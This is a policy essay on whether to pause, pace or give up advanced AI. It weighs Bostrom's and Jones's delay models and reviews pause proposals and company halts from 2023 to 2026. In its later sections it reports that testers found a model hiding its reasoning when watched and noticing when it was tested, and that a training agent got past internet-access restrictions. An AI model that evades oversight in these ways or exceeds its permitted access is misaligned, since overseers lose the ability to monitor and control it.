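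American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

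The day after the American announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). Three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

These statements are weak evidence about which game the two governments think they are playing. A president who believed the risk was 5 percent would refuse to slow down, and so would one who believed it was 20 percent but expected China to build anyway. A channel for reporting incidents could help distinguish these cases, because governments that share evidence of dangerous behaviour may come to similar views of the risk. But it would not limit what either side may build.

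Governments might also act too late. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Goertzel and Pitt's view that governments might not regulate AGI until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made AGI obvious to everyone. Full AGI might then arrive before governments could finish negotiating a treaty.

Defection is somewhat easier to prevent among companies than among states. Miller expected each company to take more risks as the number of developers grew, because each would reason that somebody else would take them anyway. A government can stop this by applying the same rule to every company in its territory. No higher authority can do the same for governments that are racing each other.

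### The size of the lead

How quickly a rival could take the lead depends on how far behind it is. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of 7 months.

Chinese models still clearly trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 in September 2026 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models across many tests. Xiaomi put its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. All three Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could limit the next generation of such models, but nobody could recall the ones already published.

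A seven-month lead may matter much more once AI does most of the research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a case in which automated research makes progress ten times faster, so seven months would bring almost six years of progress at the ordinary pace. The leader would be more tempted to continue and the follower more afraid of letting the leader do so, which is a reason to reach an agreement before research speeds up that much.

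Until then, the lag lets the leader stop first for a while. If Chinese developers kept their pace after an American halt, they would need about seven months on average to catch up. They might need longer, because some of their progress has come from studying American models and they have fewer advanced chips. The United States could therefore stop for a few months, see whether China did the same, and resume without having fallen behind. It would still have given up much of its lead, which a president who thinks the risk is small has no reason to do.

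## The benefits lost through delay

Even if every rival stopped too, a halt would still deprive people of whatever good AI might have done in the meantime. Joy never weighed that good against the danger, and his critics thought his argument failed because of this omission.

### More and Kurzweil on what Joy left out

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* calls relinquishment unethical as well as unworkable. Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, wrote that he too worried about human extinction, and that he saw it happening every day as people aged and died one at a time. He called this a "serial extinction" that people excuse because it has always been with them. He also compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they give up little by believing and might gain eternal life. Such an argument works only if the cautious choice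 requires little sacrifice. More believed that relinquishment would be a disastrous sacrifice, since billions of people would go on dying of diseases that genetic engineering and nanotechnology might cure.

Kurzweil asked in "Promise and Peril" whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were abandoning bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. He also doubted that many people would return to the poverty and disease of two centuries ago to escape the dangers of modern inventions.

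Both men were defending all three of Joy's technologies, and their best examples come from medicine. A possible cancer treatment is a reason to continue with genetic engineering, but it is a reason to build AGI only if AGI would find the treatment sooner. More would have rejected relinquishment even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge above mere survival. This argument won't persuade anyone who mainly wants to survive.

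The objection to giving up AGI in particular is that people would lose economic growth, protection against other dangers, and AI-driven medicine that might save lives. Branwen argued only that governments could slow chip progress, not that they should. He conceded the loss of growth and wrote that any delay in growth kills people.

### Lives lost in a year of waiting

Suppose a safe superintelligence would end almost all deaths, an assumption that favors More's argument. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), or about 62 million a year. The world's population is about 8.3 billion, so about 0.75 percent of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay. If we count only present lives, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

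The exact condition is slightly easier to meet. If the risk is p now and p′ after a year, the expected share of people who survive is 1 − p without the delay and 0.9925 × (1 − p′) with it. The delay pays if

p − p′ > 0.0075 × (1 − p′).

When the remaining risk is 50 percent, a fall of less than 0.4 percentage points is enough to make a delay worthwhile, because there is an even chance that the people who died waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. The table leaves out this correction and shows roughly how many percentage points the risk has to fall for a delay to be worthwhile.

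| Length of delay | AI would prevent all deaths | Half of deaths | A tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 5 years | 3.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 20 years | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The last column may be closer to the truth for some time, since a cure doesn't save everyone as soon as it exists. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, mostly of causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. But slow distribution doesn't by itself make delaying AI less harmful. If the cures reach people ten years after the AI is ready, postponing the AI by a year still postpones the cures by a year.

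Whether delay is worthwhile depends largely on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and safety researchers remove a fifth of what remains each year. It falls by 2 points in the first year, about 0.8 in the fifth and less than 0.7 in the sixth. On the generous assumption about medicine, waiting would therefore do more good than harm for five years, but not after that. If safety research stalls, further waiting loses lives without reducing the risk, however high the risk still is. Nobody has measured how fast a delay would reduce the risk, so this calculation shows only what a supporter of delay has to believe.

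The average also hides a conflict between people's interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying within a year, while an 80-year-old's chance is around 5 percent. A year's delay that cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore be worthwhile for the 20-year-old but not for the 80-year-old. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner, as should the poor, who have less to lose and more to gain.

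### Bostrom's model for existing people

Bostrom first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that success would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

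The 97 percent figure is startling, but it applies only if the alternative is a permanent ban. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while the risk falls. Let p₀ be the risk at the start, r the continuous rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). The average expected life is longest if people wait for

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

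years, or don't wait at all if this is negative. When safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is zero for a starting risk of 5 percent, eight months for 20 percent and a little over nine years for 50 percent. Both very fast and very slow progress shorten the wait. With fast progress the risk is soon low, and with slow progress there is little to gain by waiting.

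These waits are probably too short, because the death rate in the formula is too high. Forty years of remaining life imply a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent only if people of all ages are equally likely to die. Most people are far from old age, so the real rate is about 0.75 percent. Using that figure raises the best wait for a starting risk of 20 percent from eight months to about eleven years.

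Counting survivors directly gives the same answer. If developers launch immediately, 80 percent of people survive on average. After eleven years, about 92 percent of them would still be alive and the risk would have fallen to about 6 percent, so about 86 percent would survive both the wait and the launch. Eleven years is slightly too long a wait, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. A starting risk of 5 percent would still not justify waiting.

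The results are also sensitive to how people value the future. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount future years of life by 3 percent a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best wait returns to zero. Bostrom says his adjustments don't overturn the general pattern of fairly short waits, but they offer little guidance to anyone facing this particular risk.

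Bostrom's most practical suggestion depends on when safety research is most productive. He expects a burst of progress once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system. He assumes rates that would cut the risk almost in half within sixteen months, after which progress slows sharply. Under these assumptions, it would be best to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before using it widely, or in his words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the rates are guesses, and developers might be unable to pause at that point. Bostrom says that any lead the front-runner has amounts to a few months.

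### What growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice that includes gains in consumption. The first model in his paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) assumes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but that each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Jones infers from the sums Americans accept for bearing small risks of death that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times the $40,000 that person consumes in a year. In the model, using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below 10, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction.

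The ratio rises as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 the ratio rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the limit on the ratio falls to 5, and an average American should not run the AI at all.

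Poorer people should accept a higher risk. At γ = 2, Jones's formula implies that an American with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, well below the limit of 5. This person should want to run the AI at a risk that the average American should refuse.

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to use AI, and extinction either happens immediately or never does. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

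| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Halving the death rate matters much more, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. So the case against delay depends mainly on More's claim about disease and death, and only a little on growth, at least for people who are already fairly rich.

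Jones does not model waiting until the risk is lower, but the loss from a year's delay can be calculated from his formulas. At γ = 2 and a low level of risk, losing a year of faster growth is about as bad as adding 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If AI would also halve the death rate, the loss from a year's delay is equivalent to about 0.6 points. That is close to the 0.75 points from counting deaths alone, although Jones assumes a smaller medical benefit and a higher baseline death rate.

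Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses. He later found that his program had sometimes returned a pause that was better only than slightly longer or shorter ones. After he corrected the code, the best pause was longer than zero in some cases.

### Other dangers and later generations

The third loss More described was defence, because he thought that only people with the most advanced technology could protect themselves from accidents and attacks by others. A superintelligence might, for example, design a vaccine against an engineered virus within days, and people remain more exposed to such threats until one is built. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk from AGI against such background dangers and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

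In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic destroys humanity's future within a century at about 1 in 30. Spread evenly, that is about 0.03 percentage points a year. Even if superintelligence would eliminate this risk, a year's delay would be justified if it reduced AI risk by more than 0.03 points. Accepting an AI risk of several percent therefore makes sense only if further safety work would hardly lower it. Ord's number is a guess, and AI may be making an engineered pandemic more likely. Bostrom thinks that specialised systems could help people make new bioweapons, and that a sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI would more likely be a rise than a fall.

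For anyone who cares about later generations, these other dangers matter much more than the 62 million deaths a year. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that an advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of people for the billions of years that galaxies last. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, which is also the average loss from a 1 percent chance of extinction. He concluded that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

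The 2003 and 2026 papers reach opposite conclusions about haste mainly because they count different people. The later paper deliberately considers only people now alive and leaves future generations for another time. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not call this the correct moral view, but thought it might be part of a more plausible one. One critic replied that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a tiny chance of immortality. Another pointed out that the calculation leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end.

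Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar complaint and adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. A survey could test this. Requiring consent also poses a problem for supporters of a long ban, since people with fatal illnesses might not agree to wait.

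Jones raises a related doubt about his own method. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies poses the same risk to each individual as the certain death of a random tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because it could leave nobody alive. These people would want a longer delay than a count of present lives supports, even if they gave future generations far less weight than Bostrom did in 2003.

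### Delay and permanent relinquishment

A permanent ban would forfeit the benefits that a delay only postpones. For people now alive, the difference depends on age, since a sixty-year ban would outlast nearly everyone now over 40. For later generations, the difference matters enormously. Bostrom's 2003 argument covered both extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become. Someone who accepts that argument could welcome a thousand-year delay and still think that giving up superintelligence forever would be a catastrophe if no other technology could take its place.

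Jones's results show how much the length of the ban matters. If society gives much more weight to the future and AI would halve the death rate, the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from about 30 percent to 91 percent, assuming unlimited consumption. This appears to be the reverse of Bostrom's 2003 conclusion because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, while Bostrom compared using it sooner with using it later. Losing AI's benefits permanently is much worse if the future is long, whereas a temporary loss becomes relatively unimportant.

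Supporters of a ban can reply that, because extinction is irreversible, legislators who aren't sure whether superintelligence is safe can ban it now and repeal the ban if they later change their minds. Bostrom worries that they would never reconsider. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. The people in charge will also usually be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group of them may prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, except where one authority controls the timing. An effective worldwide ban needs something close to such an authority, so the best-enforced bans would be the most likely to become permanent by accident.

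### Narrow AI and harmless computing

People might not have to give up most of the benefits. Almost any proposed ban on AGI would allow narrow AI such as AlphaFold, which has given biologists predicted structures for some 200 million proteins. If systems like it could deliver half of the medical benefit of superintelligence, a year without superintelligence would lead to the deaths of about 0.4 percent of the people now alive, instead of 0.75 percent.

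Bostrom accepts that better narrow medicine would also make it safer to wait, because more people would live long enough to benefit from whatever came later. In one version of his model, the best pause for a system with a starting risk of 80 percent is just over six years, but it rises to 18 years if medicine has already lowered the death rate to 1 in 1,400. He suggests that a treatment that reduced age-related decline by 90 percent might justify fifty years of safety work before launching AGI.

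He doesn't expect such a treatment soon, since new medicines have to go through long trials and then reach people all over the world. Superintelligence would also face some of these obstacles. It could choose better drugs to test, but trials would still take years to show whether a treatment against ageing was safe, unless a simulation could replace them. This narrows the gap between the two kinds of AI during the first years, which matter most for a short delay.

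How much narrow AI can do is still uncertain. Predicting a protein's shape suits narrow AI because the problem is well defined and there are many known answers to learn from. Working out why people age may require a system that can read widely, form theories and plan experiments, which would be much closer to AGI. Narrow systems are also a weak substitute for AGI as a source of economic growth, because Jones's 10 percent annual growth assumes that AI takes over much of the work of invention. On his figures, though, people in rich countries would lose relatively little by forgoing that growth.

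Whether narrow AI stays available depends on the kind of ban. A limit on very large training runs would not affect AlphaFold, but a limit on all chips would. Training AlphaFold 2 required up to 10²² operations, which would take one of Berglas's 10-megahertz machines about 30 million years. Such a limit would also affect computing unrelated to AI, since meteorologists and engineers would have to give up most of their simulations.

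Even a milder limit on chip making would raise prices. *Slowing Moore's Law* notes that it would probably act as a minimum price for processing power, and that those harmed would include developing countries and makers of devices with cheap built-in processors, such as medical monitors and car brakes. The poorest buyers would then pay for protection against a danger from the largest data centres. Restricting only those data centres would spare them most of this cost, at least until better algorithms made smaller computers dangerous.

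## Pauses and conditional prohibitions since 2023

Most of the halts proposed since 2023 would apply only to the most capable AI systems and would not restrict cheap processors. Their supporters usually say how the extra time should be used. A pause is also meant to end. Joy wanted people to give up certain knowledge because it was too dangerous to have, whereas someone who asks for a pause may want superintelligence as much as anyone, but later and built more carefully.

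The first widely read request for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied in the magazine *Time* with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), in which he called for a worldwide halt with no end date. The institute asked for a prohibition in its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", and that September Amodei made his own proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

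| Proposal | What stops | Who is bound | For how long | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI developers | At least six months | Time, though powerful systems should follow only once people are confident that the risks are manageable |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | All new large training runs | Everyone, including governments and armed forces | Indefinitely | No stated test |
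| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Until the conditions are met | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody | No period | Does not apply |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Nothing outright, but capabilities improve more slowly | Leading companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | Perhaps long enough to gain a year or two | No stated test |

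### The 2023 letter and Yudkowsky's reply

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted developers and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They asked for a public and verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify it, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed how little would stop. It said that companies could go on selling existing systems and doing most of their research, and that only a few developers could train anything beyond GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the same month as the letter.

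It was still unclear exactly what those few would have to stop. The letter refers to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, but the FAQs refer to "larger" ones. A better-designed model can be more powerful without being larger, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute. So a rival could not check whether its own next model was over the limit, as it could with a threshold in FLOP.

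The letter did not stop training. Business Insider reported that Elon Musk was among its first 1,125 signatories, and in July he announced a new AI company, xAI. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini models, and in December that the largest beat GPT-4 on most tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. For at least part of the six months, OpenAI, the leading developer, may have been doing what the letter asked simply because it had not planned to train GPT-5 then.

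Yudkowsky thought the six-month pause was better than nothing, but he did not sign the letter because he believed it understated the danger and asked for too little. He argued that engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone, so the first attempt has to succeed. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of chips, track every chip sold, cap the compute anyone could use to train an AI system, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. He might have exempted AI trained only to solve problems in biology.

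He didn't say when the halt should end. AI research had taken more than 60 years to get to GPT-4, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He recognized that a fixed ceiling would fail as algorithms improved, so he proposed lowering it over the years. But a ceiling that started at 10²⁵ operations and fell by a factor of three every year would be about 5 × 10¹⁰ after thirty years, which an RTX 4090 can perform in less than a thousandth of a second. A halt of that length would work only if algorithmic progress slowed a great deal.

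Yudkowsky's proposal is very similar to Berglas's, and its effect on older people would be similar to that of Joy's. But Yudkowsky objected to building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge, and didn't claim that nobody should ever build it.

### Bans that might never end

The Statement on Superintelligence has no end date either. One signatory explained in Asia Times that it is "not a call for a temporary pause" but a call for a global ban. The statement is narrower than Yudkowsky's halt because it forbids only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute argued in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that ordinary AI tools could help people flourish and solve their most pressing problems while the ban was in force.

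More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Much of the public seems to have agreed with them. In the comments on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), Greg Colbourn quoted a poll in which 64 percent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

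This ban would work as a delay if scientists could learn enough from weaker systems to agree that superintelligence was safe. But perhaps nobody can know how a superintelligence will behave without building one. The ban would then prevent scientists from getting the evidence needed to lift it, and it would last forever even if superintelligence would in fact have been safe. The ban would also be permanent if nobody can make superintelligence safe, as the signatories would want. In both of these cases, the ban is relinquishment in practice.

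Researchers can do much more now than in 2023, which is the best reason to expect something better. They can look inside models for signs of deception and study actual cases of AI agents escaping control. Anyone who believes, as Amodei does, that people can build AI safely should also expect scientists to be able to show it eventually. On that view the ban might be fairly short, so optimists have less reason to oppose it than they may think.

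This reply is less convincing about the word "consensus". The statement doesn't specify who counts as a scientist, how many of them have to agree, or who would announce that they agreed. A determined minority might be able to keep the ban in place for decades, while a government that wanted to lift it could appoint a panel likely to agree. The demand for public support is similarly vague, since the signatories don't say whether support in one country would be enough. Legislators could settle these questions, but their answers would largely decide whether the ban was temporary.

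### From pausing to pacing

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, might make it easier for people to lose control of AI. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most capable systems.

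The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, found senior executives among the signatories. The signatories asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. According to the letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, this is because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

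So the employees wanted a brake, without saying when anyone should use it. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan defend preparing the brake first. They work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally favors faster technological progress, and they think slowing AI could deprive people of new medicines and much else. But they argue that the government should prepare now, with measures that would do little harm if the fears turned out to be exaggerated. That seems right for measures like better monitoring, but preparing doesn't help much if the dangerous period begins before the preparations are complete.

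Amodei went further in September and said that companies should slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet. He wrote that slowing down doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each system safe, and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would confirm that they had. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

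His plan is stricter at its far end than its title suggests, with four levels of possible agreement with China that run from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. One intermediate level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles. The newspaper objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. Nathan Lambert raised a similar objection to the whole idea in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, arguing that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

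A rule can also slow progress without measuring its speed. In November Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. An evaluator inside the company can check a date fairly easily. If a new generation takes four months, the wait makes it only about 12 percent longer. If automated research ever cut a generation to two weeks, the same wait would halve the speed. The rule therefore has the most effect when progress is fastest, although two weeks may be far too short to understand what a new system can do.

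Other critics question the motive for pacing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would help established companies because new ones couldn't afford to comply, and adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Rules that applied only to the largest training runs would spare most newcomers. But an agreement to slow down tends to preserve established companies' lead, and an evaluator has some reason to please a client that pays it $1 billion. These incentives are a good argument for having governments choose and pay the evaluators, but they aren't much evidence about whether the danger is real.

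In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called pausing both infeasible and undesirable, but added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". The Statement on Superintelligence would forbid superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, whereas Amodei would continue development until his company concludes that AI can't be built safely. If the evidence stays unclear for a long time, which is quite likely, development would remain forbidden under the statement but continue under Amodei's rule.

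Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that applied to everyone. If so, Amodei's real objection is to stopping alone. Otherwise, he must think that AI's benefits and the prospects for safety justify continuing even without a rival.

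### What the companies have stopped

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were not good enough for the systems it was building. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a similar exception in OpenAI's 2025 safety rules, which allow the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

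Altman then said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

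These halts were very narrow. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and no rival had to do the same. According to Rodriguez, outside testers later found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

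In late September OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. It paused all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or running of them that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. These steps were much closer to a real pause because they had a condition for resuming instead of an end date, but OpenAI was still the only judge of that condition.

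Anthropic's delay in November was unusual because no incident had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Anthropic delayed the model even though it had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks.

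Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Musk thought this was the more realistic kind of restraint. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue while companies kept new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release protects people from misuse by customers, but the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one, so for anyone who worries mainly about recursive self-improvement, halting releases alone leaves most of the danger in place.

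A leading AI company can clearly stop a large training run, wait and start again without collapsing, which was less obvious in 2023. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether several companies would stop together and stay stopped while one of them was losing money. State lawmakers asked for something like this joint pause in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in early September, and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

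*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop the relevant work and tell other developers, who would stop similar work too. They would all resume once they had adequate precautions. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent agreed that a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under such a scheme, the attack on Hugging Face might have halted similar work across the industry. One obstacle is that competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce, which is why Amodei asked for a legal exemption.

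### Too short, too ignorant or too hard to end

A rough calculation can test Yudkowsky's complaint that six months is too short. Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and that safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Six months would reduce the risk to about 8.9 percent, Anthropic's six weeks to about 9.7 percent, and two years to 6.4 percent. Amodei hopes that a year or two would "greatly reduce" the risk, but even halving it in two years would require researchers to remove about 29 percent of the remaining risk each year.

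A short pause could be useful if people had a specific task to finish. Six months might be enough to write safety rules or place evaluators in every company. In a six-week pause, moving 100 engineers to safety work may matter more than the delay itself. Even six months would be far too short for anyone who, like Yudkowsky, thinks the basic science is missing.

Amodei objected to the 2023 letter because he thought researchers could learn little about safety from the models of that time, which could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own. He compared it to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Researchers who stop at weak systems may spend a pause on the wrong problems. The objection has some merit, since nobody could have learned from GPT-4 how a thousand agents would behave together.

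But Amodei also calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. As Rodriguez points out, researchers could still study existing models during a halt on training new ones. If Amodei is right about how much there is to learn from them, that work could continue for a long time. His reason for rejecting a pause in 2023 has therefore become a reason to consider one now. He could answer that researchers learn more if models keep improving slowly. At half speed, two years of development would take four, and researchers could study each new system along the way. But developers would also keep getting closer to a system too dangerous to study, without knowing exactly when they would reach it.

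Bostrom's worry about endless postponement also applies to pauses. A government might be reluctant to take the blame for restarting, particularly if a hardware overhang had built up. But judging by the evidence so far, a pause that a company imposes on itself is probably too easy to end. OpenAI ended its August halts within weeks and then released a model that its testers couldn't vouch for.

A legal pause could end too soon or last too long, depending largely on what happens if legislators do nothing. If the law has an expiry date, training resumes unless they vote to extend the pause, even if nobody has made AI any safer. If the law has a condition and no date, the ban continues until somebody certifies that the condition has been met. A legislature could combine the two by requiring a vote every two years, with a published assessment of the safety research before each one. Supporters of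 relinquishment would then have to keep persuading legislators, and companies couldn't simply wait for the pause to expire.

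## Compute governance and treaties that limit AI chips

Officials can enforce a halt, whether it ends on a set date or when a condition is met, only if they know who is training which AI systems, and the usual way to find out is to track AI chips. Compute governance means using control or knowledge of these chips to regulate AI, whether or not the aim is to stop it. Governments already do a lot of this, mostly for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI want to use the same tools to enforce something much closer to Berglas's moratorium.

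### Why compute can be governed

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper has 19 authors, several of them then at OpenAI. They argue that compute has four useful properties:

- It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.
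- It is excludable, which means a supplier can keep a chip away from someone. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, since officials can count chips and operations.
- Very few firms can design the chips, make them, or build the machines that print them.

In an appendix they compare compute with uranium, the material that Joy had contrasted with freely copied ideas.

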